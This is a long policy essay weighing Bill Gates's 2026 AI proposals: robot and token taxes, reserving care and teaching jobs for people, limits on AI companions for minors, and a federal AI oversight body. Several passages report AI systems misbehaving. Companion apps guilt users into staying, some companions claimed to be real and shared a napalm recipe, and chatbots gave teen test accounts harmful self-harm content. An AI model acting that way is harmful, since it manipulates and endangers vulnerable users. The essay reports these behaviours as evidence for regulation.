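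In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated a robot tax that would balance the gain in equality against the lost output. They based it on estimates of how much industrial robots had lowered American wages at different income levels, and arrived at a tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also found that the best tax may fall as robots spread, even if inequality is growing.

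Costinot and Werning's range would mean a tax of $1,500 to $5,550 on the $150,000 robot, at most about half of the employer payroll tax on the worker. Gates suggested in 2017 that the robot be taxed at "a similar level" to the worker, which would be much higher. If he meant all the federal payroll and income taxes on a $50,000 wage, the tax would be about $34,400 over three years, or 23 percent of the robot's price, far more than either paper supports.

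Guerreiro and his coauthors conclude that the tax should eventually fall to zero because young people can move into work that robots can't do. But if Gates is right about AI and it can do nearly every kind of work, there may be no such jobs, and the reason for ending the tax disappears. Costinot and Werning's estimates come from industrial robots, which mostly affected factory workers, and nobody has comparable estimates for the AI agents of 2026.

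In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the tax burden to shift away from labor. They distinguish AI services that people buy for themselves from AI that businesses use as productive capital. Taxing only the services would follow Diamond and Mirrlees's advice, but it would exempt a customer-support system that replaces 40 people, so it could raise money without slowing automation. Their longer working paper, *Public finance in the age of AI*, warns that consumption by people could eventually shrink as a tax base too. *The future of tax policy* suggests that governments may then have to tax the resources that advanced AI systems accumulate.

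### "A little inefficiency"

Gates concedes that his tax would be inefficient, but he argues that critics overlook the wider value of work and that a society with so much innovation can "afford a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed".

He is probably right if the tax is low. The waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. Suppose businesses would spend $100 billion a year on robots, and each 1 percent increase in price reduces their purchases by 1 percent. A 3 percent tax would then waste about $45 million a year and collect nearly $3 billion. A 23 percent tax would waste about $2.6 billion and collect about $18 billion. These figures leave out any effect on long-term growth, which was Seamans's concern. A rich country could clearly afford the lower tax, but it would keep few people employed.

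Free-market critics think the cost would be higher because machines generally help workers. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that cheaper products lead to new jobs. Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, says taxing AI to help workers "gets the economics backward". The International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade group, has said Gates is trying to solve a problem "that does not exist", according to Manufacturing Dive.

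The Cato Institute (2026) supports this view by citing a research review to say that 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That seems much too high. Capital earns roughly a third of national income, which in the simplest standard model implies a wage increase of about a third of 1 percent. More importantly, such averages come from a time when most new machines still needed people to run them. Cato concedes that the future could be different, which is what Gates claims.

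Gates's point about the value of work is stronger. Economic models usually treat work as something people put up with for the pay, but he cites research suggesting that factory closures contribute to opioid overdose deaths in parts of the United States. If jobs benefit families and communities in ways that wages don't reflect, employers will cut too many of them. A hiring subsidy addresses this more directly than a tax on machines, which would also fall on many machines that never put anyone's job at risk.

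### Cheaper workers and higher taxes on profits

Cutting the employer's payroll tax would close the gap in the robot example completely. It would help workers compete with robots, software and foreign suppliers, and nobody would need to define a robot or a token. But payroll taxes pay for Social Security and much of Medicare, and abolishing the employer's half would cost roughly $800 billion a year.

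A payroll tax cut limited to young workers would cost far less and would help the group whose hiring has suffered most in jobs exposed to AI. Starting in 2007, Sweden cut the employer's payroll tax on young workers from about 31 to 15 percent. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Young workers' wages did not rise relative to those of slightly older workers, so employers kept the saving and hired more people. American payroll taxes are much lower, so a cut could save employers less, though Congress could add a hiring credit.

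Governments would have to replace the lost revenue. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are debating which tax to choose before deciding what it should achieve. Leddy reports that they expect a specific AI tax to do much less than its supporters hope, and would rather reform taxes on capital in general. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, also favor broader taxes on capital gains, along with write-off rules that treat automation and labor more equally.

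Congress could raise money from AI without discouraging useful machines by increasing the tax on profits and keeping the immediate write-off. With a 21 percent tax, the government in effect pays 21 percent of a robot's cost through the write-off and later takes 21 percent of what the robot earns. The tax therefore doesn't change whether a robot is worth buying, even at 30 percent. The government collects most from companies with unusually large profits, and much of the money from AI may go to such companies. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes, also prefers taxing profits to denying data centers the write-off. Congress could remove the subsidy for borrowing by no longer letting companies deduct the interest on equipment they have already written off.

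This combination fits Gates's two aims better than a token tax does, because lower payroll taxes encourage hiring while the tax on profits raises the money. Its main weakness is that profits can move abroad almost as easily as computing. An AI company can transfer its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary to use it. A higher rate would therefore need tighter rules against tax havens, which Wamhoff and his coauthors also recommend.

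## Keeping some jobs for people

A tax makes automation more expensive, but an employer can pay it and replace the worker anyway. Gates's Human Reserved proposal would set some work aside for people outright. He likes the name because it reminds him of nature reserves, which he describes as places people could build on, "but we choose not to because the loss would be too great" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*).

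Gates's idea came partly from the care of his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. In the later stages, paid caregivers looked after him day and night. Gates (2026), in *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, the Italian translation of the August essay, recalls that his father could not always tell them when he was hungry, but they always knew. Gates thinks no robot could or should have done this work. He sees no technical obstacle to a robot telling a patient that a disease is incurable, but writes that "it shouldn't."

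Companies often keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks what an AI system does, because the system makes mistakes. As Redmond Channel Partner points out, this reason disappears once the system is reliable, whereas Gates wants a reason that would still hold. So he can predict that AI will be able to replace teachers and doctors and still want to protect some of their work without contradicting himself.

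### For the patient's sake or the worker's

Gates would reserve some work because the person receiving it needs a human there, and other work because the people doing it can't realistically change careers. A dying patient may need a human doctor. But the buyer of a new house probably doesn't care who laid the bricks, so the only reason to reserve bricklaying is to protect bricklayers.

The law should depend on why a job is being kept for people. Gates told Axios that people would do some jobs "forever", while others would get temporary protection, for example in manufacturing, where older workers have little chance of starting again. If patients need a human to do a job, future patients will too, so permanent protection makes sense. Protection for the worker's sake can end when the worker retires. A 55-year-old reaches full retirement age under Social Security in 12 years. A temporary rule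 should cover only the people who hold the job now, because if employers could keep hiring young people into it, there would always be older workers to protect.

Gates wants a mix of people and AI in teaching and health care. He told Axios that "you wouldn't want to completely ban" AI there, and in his essay he describes a human in charge who uses the technology to do more. This could improve the service without saving many jobs. A school with one teacher in charge of 200 pupils and their AI tutors could fit that description. To protect teaching jobs, the law would also have to limit class sizes.

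Even the terminal diagnosis is a less clear case than Gates suggests. American hospitals now put most test results online as soon as they are ready, so some patients already learn from a screen that they have cancer. In a survey published in 2023 by Bryan Steitz and colleagues, about 96 percent of more than 8,000 patients who had looked up results this way wanted to keep getting them immediately, even before a doctor had contacted them. Presumably few of these patients had received a terminal diagnosis, so the survey does not settle the question. But it suggests that a right to hear the news from a person would suit patients better than a rule that makes everyone wait to hear it that way.

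### The 40 percent figure

Gates has tried to work out how much employment a society could preserve by reserving jobs for people. He told Axios that "in a very extreme form of it" he could imagine reserving 40 percent of jobs at first, adding, "But that's as high as I can get." GeekWire reported that he had talked with Claude about ways of reaching 40 percent, including shorter workdays and earlier retirement.

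The two interviews are compatible. Gates looked for ways to reserve more jobs but could not get past 40 percent. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes 'Human Reserved' jobs and a tax on AI tokens* reports that at most 40 percent of jobs could "realistically" be reserved, which makes the figure sound more practical than he did. People may keep many jobs that no law protects, so the figure is not a forecast that the other 60 percent will disappear.

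Rough arithmetic shows why he called it extreme. Health care, social assistance and education provide about a quarter of American payroll jobs. Even if Congress reserved all of those jobs, including administrative ones such as billing, and every job in construction and manufacturing, the total would be slightly below 40 percent.

Shorter hours would spread the reserved work among more people without increasing the amount of it. Suppose only 40 percent of today's working hours were left. On a 40-hour week, 40 percent of today's workers would have jobs. On a 24-hour week, about 67 percent would, but at the same hourly pay each would earn 40 percent less.

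Gates has talked about shorter working weeks before, asking on television, "Should we just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" (Fortune, 2025). France cut its standard week from 39 to 35 hours around 2000, partly to spread work among more people. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá found that total employment did not change, although some firms replaced workers who had become more expensive.

### Laws that already protect human work

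News reports disagree about how Gates would keep machines out of reserved jobs. His New York Times interview, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says he wants to prohibit AI from replacing people in some jobs. The Next Web says he would use taxes instead. In the essay, Gates presents the tax as a separate proposal and asks how to stop companies from getting around the rules on reserved work, which supports the Times account.

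Governments, employers and unions have tried several versions of such rules:

| Rule | What it keeps for people | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline, since 1949 | Pumping fuel | Attendants kept their jobs; economists estimate that such bans cost drivers a few cents a gallon |
| State bans on practising law without a license | Legal advice and representation | Low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation |
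| California's nurse staffing law, in force since 2004 | A minimum number of nurses for each group of patients | Hospitals employed more nurses and nurses' pay rose; researchers disagree about whether patients did better |
| California's 2024 law on health insurers | The decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary | Insurers may use AI, but a licensed clinician has to make the decision |
| Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy | Therapy, though therapists may use AI for paperwork and support | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation; people can still confide in a general chatbot |
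| The 1960 agreement on West Coast docks | Work or income for registered dockworkers | Employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund and could bring in new machinery |

The gasoline ban is encouraging for Gates in that it has preserved a job for more than 75 years at little cost to each customer. But fuel is a small purchase that takes only a minute of somebody's time. Care for a person with Alzheimer's can take all day, so any rule that raises its hourly price costs a family far more.

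Licensing can make a service scarce as well as expensive. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some American states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raised wages but reduced employment in the occupation by more than a quarter. A rule that forbids cheaper helpers leaves more poor people without legal help, though lawyers' fees are not the only reason they go without it. Gates would have to make sure that a law meant to guarantee service from a human did not leave people unable to get the service.

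The dock agreement is the best model for protecting workers who can't change careers. Registered dockworkers got guarantees against layoffs and money for early retirement, and the ports could still become more efficient. Shipping companies and their customers did not have to keep paying indefinitely for unneeded work.

### Home care as a test case

Gates admits he doesn't know who should decide which work to reserve, what criteria they should use, how to stop companies from cheating, or what would happen to international trade. Home care is a good test case for these questions because it resembles the work his father's caregivers did.

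In the United States, state governments could make most of the decisions. They already regulate home care agencies, and they run Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, which pays for most long-term care at home. Medicaid assessors work out how many hours of help a client needs, and they could also decide how many of those hours a person has to provide. Clients should have a say too, since somebody might want human company at dinner but prefer a machine's help in the bathroom. Gates expects countries to choose differently, and he thinks Japan might welcome robot caregivers because it has too few young workers to look after its old people.

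Reserving an aide's whole job for people would be a mistake. An aide may bathe and dress a client, cook, help them out of bed, remind them to take their medicine and keep them company. If all these tasks were reserved for people, a family could not use an automatic pill reminder. A more sensible rule would let machines give reminders, watch for falls at night and help with lifting, but require an aide for bathing, feeding and regular visits.

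Gates valued most that the caregivers knew his father was hungry when he couldn't tell them, but no law could guarantee that. A state can require a two-hour visit, but an exhausted aide who has never met the client may notice very little. Paying aides decently and keeping them with the same clients would probably do more for clients than reserving the job for people.

A 2016 federal law requires states to record electronically who provides a Medicaid home visit, where, and for how long. These records would give inspectors some help in catching agencies that send a robot and bill for a person.

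Companies that employ a person in name only are harder to catch. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, though a human technically made every decision. A care agency could do something similar by putting one supervisor in charge of 50 robots. The law would therefore need to set a minimum length for visits and a maximum number of clients per aide. It should probably apply only to agencies, because few people would accept inspectors checking how families care for their own relatives.

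Foreign competition is a small problem for home care because tasks such as bathing have to be done in the client's home. However, a worker abroad could steer a robot in an American home. The robot maker 1X has already designed its home robot so that a remote operator can take over difficult chores. A state would have to decide whether an operator thousands of miles away counts as a human caregiver. If the purpose of reserving the job for people is to give the client human company, the operator should usually not count.

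Factory work is much harder to reserve. If the United States kept people on its clothing production lines while another country automated, American shoppers could buy the cheaper foreign clothes, and the protected workers would lose their jobs anyway. Congress could tax imports made by robots, but customs officers can't tell by looking at a shirt whether a person or a robot sewed it. American exporters would still lose their foreign customers. Trade therefore undermines temporary protection most for manufacturing workers, the example Gates gave Axios.

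### Etzioni's objection

Oren Etzioni, the AI researcher who opposes the token tax, calls Human Reserved Gates's best idea but also "his most privileged one". In GeekWire, he agrees that society should reserve "the moments when a human being is the point", such as delivering a terminal diagnosis. He rejects reserving a job because the people who do it have nowhere else to go, arguing that this makes the service more expensive and protects the job only for a while.

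Etzioni's main objection is that there may be no human available to provide care. Median pay for home health and personal care aides is $34,900 a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 765,000 job openings for them annually through 2034. A third of home care aides are immigrants, so stricter immigration enforcement could reduce the supply further. Gates's father had his caregivers because someone could pay them, and Etzioni argues that if the law reserves care work for humans when there are too few caregivers, rich families will outbid everyone else.

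Gates told Scientific American Custom Media that care like his father's "is not an option" for most families facing Alzheimer's. He has not explained how Human Reserved would make it an option for them.

The number of openings somewhat overstates the shortage. The bureau expects the occupation to add only about 740,000 jobs over the decade, so roughly nine in ten openings come from aides leaving. This makes low pay look even more important, because an agency that kept its aides would have far fewer vacancies.

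One possible reply to Etzioni is that AI will make more people available. Gates told Fortune (2023) that freed workers could "help elder people better" and allow smaller school classes. If he is right about mass job losses, many people will be looking for work. But he now doubts that an older construction worker would find care work fulfilling. Some displaced workers would be good at care and enjoy it, but probably not enough of them would take the job at $34,900 a year.

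Governments could raise aides' pay. About 4.3 million people work as aides, so an extra $10,000 each would cost around $43 billion a year before payroll taxes. A 3 percent tax on AI revenue would cover that only if the industry took in about $1.4 trillion a year. Other public money could fund the raise, and better care is valuable in itself. But a law that reserved the work for people without funding higher pay would mostly lead to waiting lists for care.

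A recent staffing rule for nursing homes shows how a requirement to employ people can fail. In 2024 the federal government ordered nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. The industry said it couldn't find enough staff. A federal judge struck down the main requirements in 2025, and Congress blocked enforcement of the rule until 2034.

Etzioni would hire more aides and use machines for the hours nobody is paid to cover. He describes Jan Worrell, who is 85 and lives alone in Washington State with ElliQ, an AI companion that talks to her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink and move around. Etzioni discloses that he serves on ElliQ's board, but independent evidence supports part of his proposal. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes and found that adopting robots increased the number of care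 workers, mainly those on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. These robots helped with tasks such as lifting and monitoring, and could not have replaced a caregiver.

The best version of Human Reserved for home care would therefore guarantee every client some hours with a person, pay for those hours with public money, and let machines help with the rest. Etzioni could accept most of that. This version would no longer keep machines out of the occupation, but it would protect the human contact that Gates valued in his father's care.

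### What remained in December

Gates kept the idea in his letter to Congress but asked for much less detail than the idea needs. Marsano quotes him urging lawmakers to identify work that "should be reserved for humans", and Fried reports that his examples include teaching. Stan's list of seven steps includes tax rules that favor employment, as part of the fourth step, but does not include reserving work for humans.

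Asking Congress to identify such work is a reasonable start, but Congress could not simply reserve teaching for people nationwide, because states license teachers and run most of the school system with local districts. California passed a law in 2024 requiring a qualified human instructor for every community college course, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2025. Congress could attach conditions to federal education or Medicaid money, but it would have to decide whether to require a person in charge, a minimum amount of human contact or a minimum number of jobs.

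Gates's second step would keep human help available in public services that try out AI, and it may protect human contact sooner. A person applying for food aid could use the AI or speak to an official, whichever was quicker, and nobody would have to decide which occupations to close to machines.

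## Protecting children from AI companions and lost learning

Gates worries about the loss of human contact most of all for children, who are the subject of the sixth step in his letter. An adult who confides in a chatbot has usually already learned to get on with people, but a child may never learn if an AI companion offers the pleasant parts of friendship without the difficult ones.

Friends get bored, take offence and want to play something else. Children who want to keep their friends have to notice this and apologize or compromise, and they get better at it with practice. Gates says AI companions "don't push you outside your comfort zone". A child who spends every evening with one gets less practice, so other children become harder to deal with and the companion becomes more attractive.

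In Senate testimony, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025) supported the first part of this argument, saying that childhood exchanges with other people shape virtually all adult social behavior. But that doesn't show that companions reduce those exchanges, since the time a child spends with a companion might replace television rather than time with friends.

Gates also borrows an image from *The Anxious Generation* by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who compares children to young trees. Trees need wind to grow strong, and children need small risks so that they can cope with larger ones as adults. Gates thinks this is "even more true for AI" than for social media. But Haidt also uses the idea to argue for risky outdoor play and against overprotective parents, so an opponent of age limits could argue that a teenager who first uses an AI companion at 18 has had no practice in resisting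 one.

Gates has a similar fear about school, that AI "could also lead to many people learning less". The economist David Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, explains why this might happen. AI removes the friction from learning, because a student can get the exact answer at once with almost no effort. In both cases, Gates fears that children will skip the difficult part that they learn from.

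### What Gates wants Congress to ban

Besides age checks, the federal standards in the letter would limit how companies design AI companions for minors. Reports differ slightly on the wording. Fried describes a ban on designs "intended to replace human relationships", while Marsano mentions restrictions on designs "that replace" them. The News International, like Fried, describes the limit in terms of the design's purpose.

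A law would have to choose between intent and effect as its test. If the test were intent, a company could say its companion was meant to supplement friendships, and prosecutors would need internal documents to prove otherwise. If the test were effect, they would need evidence that the product had replaced relationships, which is very hard to get for a single app.

Congress could avoid both problems by listing the features it wants to forbid. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the apps tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving. An inspector could test for this in an afternoon, and could just as easily check for romantic role-play with minors and push notifications that say the companion misses them.

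As with frontier models, Gates prefers such standards to "piecemeal lawsuits", in The News International's paraphrase. An article in Tech Policy Press also calls for Congress to give developers a legal duty to prevent harm to minors. But lawsuits have already changed one popular companion service, Character.AI, which stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 after several families sued it. A federal standard would apply the same limits to competitors that nobody has sued yet.

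### How many teenagers use companions

The most commonly cited figure on American teenagers' use of AI companions comes from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72 percent had tried a companion at least once, about half used one at least a few times a month, and 13 percent used one every day. The Fulcrum, crediting the group, describes the 72 percent as teenagers who use AI companions.

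Companions don't usually replace friends, even for regular users. Four-fifths of the users in the survey spent more time with real friends than with companions, and only 6 percent spent less. In a Pew Research Center survey that autumn, 64 percent of teenagers used chatbots, but only 12 percent had turned to one for emotional support or advice. Twelve percent would still be millions of teenagers, and those who rely on a companion most may have the fewest alternatives.

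### Loneliness and dependence

In his essay, Gates cites a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study of more than 1,100 people who use AI companions. People with smaller social networks were the most likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Gates adds that "the heavier and more emotionally personal that use became, the worse they felt" (quoted in Walsh, 2026, *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education*).

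The researchers surveyed adult users of Character.AI once and compared heavy users with light ones. Companions may have made the heavy users unhappy, or unhappy people may have used companions more. Gates's wording suggests that the researchers followed people over time and saw them get worse as they used companions more.

Experiments can separate these explanations, but the main ones also studied adults:

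- **A month of chatbot use.** Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice, for four weeks in a 2025 study. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result is also only a correlation, and no group went without a chatbot.
- **Short-term relief.** De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. People still felt less lonely after each session when the researchers repeated the test daily for a week.

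These results are compatible, because a conversation can make someone feel better tonight and still keep them from making friends over a year. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether that happens.

Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed more than 3,800 adolescents in China twice. Those with more mental health problems in the first survey were more likely to be dependent on AI in the second, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This suggests that mental health problems lead to dependence more than the reverse. However, the study covered dependence on AI in general and came out in 2024, before companions became as capable as they are now.

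Gates's central claim, that growing up with an AI companion stunts social skills, is plausible but untested, because companions have not been common long enough for anyone to have grown up with them. It would also be unethical to give some children a companion for years to test whether it harms them.

The evidence that chatbots can give children dangerous answers is more direct. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) tested ChatGPT with 60 harmful prompts, using accounts posing as 13-year-olds. Of 1,200 responses, 53 percent contained harmful content about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. The researchers were looking for failures, so ordinary conversations would produce far fewer, and newer models may do better. But Congress can require chatbots to respond safely to suicidal children without first settling the argument about loneliness.

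That rule should cover general chatbots as well as products sold as companions, because people can come to confide in a chatbot that wasn't designed for it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork.

### Critical thinking and the Stanford review

Gates bases his warning about critical thinking on a 2025 study that linked heavier AI use to less critical thinking, especially among younger people. The College Investor notes that this evidence is a single survey. Gates appears to mean Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people in the UK. Its youngest participants were 17, so it provides very little evidence about schoolchildren. The correlation could also arise because people who dislike hard thinking hand more of it to AI.

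Much better evidence comes from *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November. Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a repository of 1,686 papers and identified 52 that could credibly show cause and effect. Most of the new studies of students took place in colleges, and only five in American schools.

In the review, using AI to understand material looks better for students' learning than having it produce their work, although neither use helps consistently.

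One of the studies it covers shows how students can learn less when AI does the work. The researchers used records from an online mathematics platform, where some problems were text that students could easily paste into a chatbot and others relied on graphs, which were harder to copy. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. They then did worse on text problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests where they could not easily use AI. The comparison is fairly convincing because general changes such as the pandemic would probably have affected both kinds of problem.

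The design of the tool can also matter. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice:

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Tutor that gave hints instead of answers | 127 percent higher | About the same |

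The hints prevented the harm, but the students who got them still learned no more than those who practised without AI.

Gates favors tools that preserve what researchers call productive struggle. In his version, the AI first explains a new idea fully and later withholds the answer when it checks the student's understanding. This is sensible, but Walker and colleagues found inconsistent results on when a tool should offer help.

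AI tutors don't always help students learn. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a randomized trial with 2,379 students at a large American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the online course, so they may have used it in place of other work that taught them more. However, the trial involved only 30 instructors, so differences between their classes could have affected the result. In another study, the same researcher found hints that a little AI mathematics practice might help struggling middle schoolers (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

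Parents and school boards have reason to be wary of more positive summaries. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 papers reached positive conclusions, but the auditors found serious flaws in them.

Still, the evidence isn't all discouraging. Deming became more optimistic after reading more than 75 studies, mostly randomized trials. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* points out that writing did not ruin memory and calculators did not destroy mathematics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot can do a whole assignment rather than just the arithmetic.

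### Rules already made

Gates's letter contains no rule for AI in schools, but the two largest American school districts have made their own. Education Week reported on them in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). On companions, Gates considers China the strictest country:

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| China's companion rules | No virtual relatives or romantic partners for minors; no designs that foster emotional dependence | Under a December 2025 draft, regulators could order changes or suspend a service |
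| New York State's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Companies must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users of all ages that the companion isn't human | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California's companion law, in force since January 2026 | Companies need a plan for suicidal users; known minors get reminders to take breaks and protection from sexual content | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
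| New York City schools, September 2026 | No student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools | The district controls school devices, accounts and classrooms |
| Los Angeles schools, September 2026 | A moratorium on generative AI for all students | The same |

The ban Gates describes is stricter than China's draft rules, which would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. The draft also required companies to interrupt anyone who had used a companion for two hours without a break, and to submit to a security assessment once they had a million registered users. An American government could copy the list of forbidden features but would have much more trouble copying the enforcement, because Chinese regulators can suspend a service without being constrained by the First Amendment.

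The two state laws mostly require warnings and crisis plans, and neither bans AI companions for minors. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have come close to a ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could keep minors from using chatbots at all.

A school ban can't stop students from using AI on their phones at home, where they do most of their homework. The mathematics study suggests that students lose out during practice, so schools may achieve more by moving practice and tests into supervised classrooms. New York City's decision to treat younger pupils differently has some support. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reports that AI's effects depend on a child's age and the skill the child is learning. But research on schoolchildren is too limited to show that a ban should cover sixth-graders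 but not ninth-graders.

Congress is also considering several bills. According to CCDH, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced two of them on 5 August. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for teenagers, as well as family accounts that let parents limit chat time and turn off alerts. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors and limit how much a chatbot remembers about them. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a third bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which addresses children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support.

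The GUARD Act comes closest to the age checks Gates wants, and goes further by barring minors from AI companions entirely. It would also make it a crime to provide chatbots that solicit minors or promote suicide, with fines of up to $100,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI intimacy is turning abusive. Congress must act*. Like the AI tax bills, all of these bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

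### The privacy cost of checking ages

A company can't identify the children among its users without checking the adults too. In Biometric Update, a policy strategist at the campaign group Fight for the Future calls the GUARD Act "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that the act could require age checks even for search engines that use AI.

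Collections of identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. A leak that linked passports to conversations with AI companions would be far worse, because people tell companions about their illnesses, marriages and sexuality.

Companies can instead estimate age from how someone uses the service, and ask for proof only when the software suspects the user is a minor. OpenAI began doing this in January 2026. This spares most adults from having to prove their age, but if a chatbot had 100 million adult users and the software mistook 5 percent of them for minors, five million would have to prove their age or accept the children's version.

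Under a California law that takes effect in January 2027, a parent enters the child's age when setting up a phone or computer, and the device tells each app only the user's age group. This is less intrusive than making users upload a passport. A determined 15-year-old could get around it with an old phone or a parent's account, but the law would still protect most younger children, and it seems the best compromise for AI companions. Congress could reserve stricter checks for sexual role-play.

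Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) notes that many state laws on children's online safety have run into First Amendment challenges. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks for pornography sites, but most conversations with an AI companion are legal for minors. A rule against manipulative features would probably be easier to defend in court than one that bars teenagers from talking to chatbots.

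### Children who have nobody else to talk to

A ban would be hardest on isolated children, such as a disabled child who rarely leaves home or a gay teenager in a hostile family. In the Common Sense survey, about four in ten companion users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion. Walker and colleagues found that AI tools designed to support well-being could improve college students' resilience and sense of social connection, but had no effect on measured depression, anxiety or stress.

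Common Sense Media nevertheless wants nobody under 18 to use AI companions. An opinion article in The Hill reports that companions in the group's tests shared a recipe for napalm, claimed to be real and increased the risks for already vulnerable teenagers. Isolated children may therefore be helped most by a good companion and harmed most by a bad one.

Design rules deal with this better than a ban. A companion could help a shy child rehearse a conversation and then encourage them to have it with a classmate. Gates's proposal would allow this if Congress used the narrower wording, since such a product is designed to lead the child back to people. But companies have little commercial reason to build it, because a child who makes friends will probably use the app less.

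### The social media argument again

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are repeating the mistakes they made with social media. Many of the nearly 100 state chatbot bills copy social media policies that Ambrose considers ineffective: age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

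Gates draws on Haidt, who blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression, but other researchers dispute that claim. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that most studies find small or no effects, and that troubled teenagers may simply use social media more. Huang and colleagues found much the same pattern with AI.

Gates replies that governments waited too long on social media and "should not wait another generation". Waiting would do harm if he is right, though a broad ban would too if he is wrong. Parental controls do little for children whose parents don't use them, which is a good reason to make the safest settings the default, as the CHATBOT Act would.

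Lawmakers could also get better evidence on AI than they had on social media. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, researchers could have checked whether those teenagers saw more of their friends, felt lonelier or just moved to another chatbot. Federal standards could require companies to give independent researchers anonymized data from before and after such changes, with families' consent.

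## New national bodies and an international organization

Gates doesn't think any existing institution can oversee all the necessary work of running the safety tests, reading the incident reports, enforcing the rules on AI companions and tracking the jobs that firms never fill. In the August essay, he therefore gives new national and international institutions the highest priority, above Human Reserved and the token tax.

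In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead*, Gates names 13 areas that AI will affect, including national security, taxes, elections and public land. A labor department may understand job losses but not security risks, and a business regulator may understand monopolies but not how chatbots affect teenagers. Each agency would deal with its own area while the effects spread to the others.

This argument is incomplete, because electricity and computers also affected everything, and governments mostly managed them through existing departments. AI differs in that a decision about a single model can affect many of the 13 areas at once. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on security grounds, but hospitals and schools lost the models too. Only someone with authority over several departments can weigh such effects against each other.

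### One body to direct federal policy

When GeekWire asked Gates whether he had taken his proposals to the Trump administration, he replied that the interviewer could tell him whom to approach there. Senators were also trying to find out who was in charge. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office in August, asks which officials decide whether a company may release, export or keep running a model, and names seven possible bodies, including the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council.

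The third step in Gates's December letter is to create a cross-agency body in the executive branch as a single point of accountability. Its main tasks would include setting independent safety benchmarks and recruiting skilled people into government, according to The News International. Gates complains that leadership is unclear on bioterrorism defense and other AI-related tasks, and he blames "responsibility scattered this widely", as quoted by Faisal.

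Reports differ on how much power the body would have. Fried writes that it could direct AI policy across agencies, while Times of Oman writes that it would have the authority to coordinate policy. The power to direct policy would let the body make the Pentagon and the Commerce Department accept decisions they dislike, rather than only call them to meetings.

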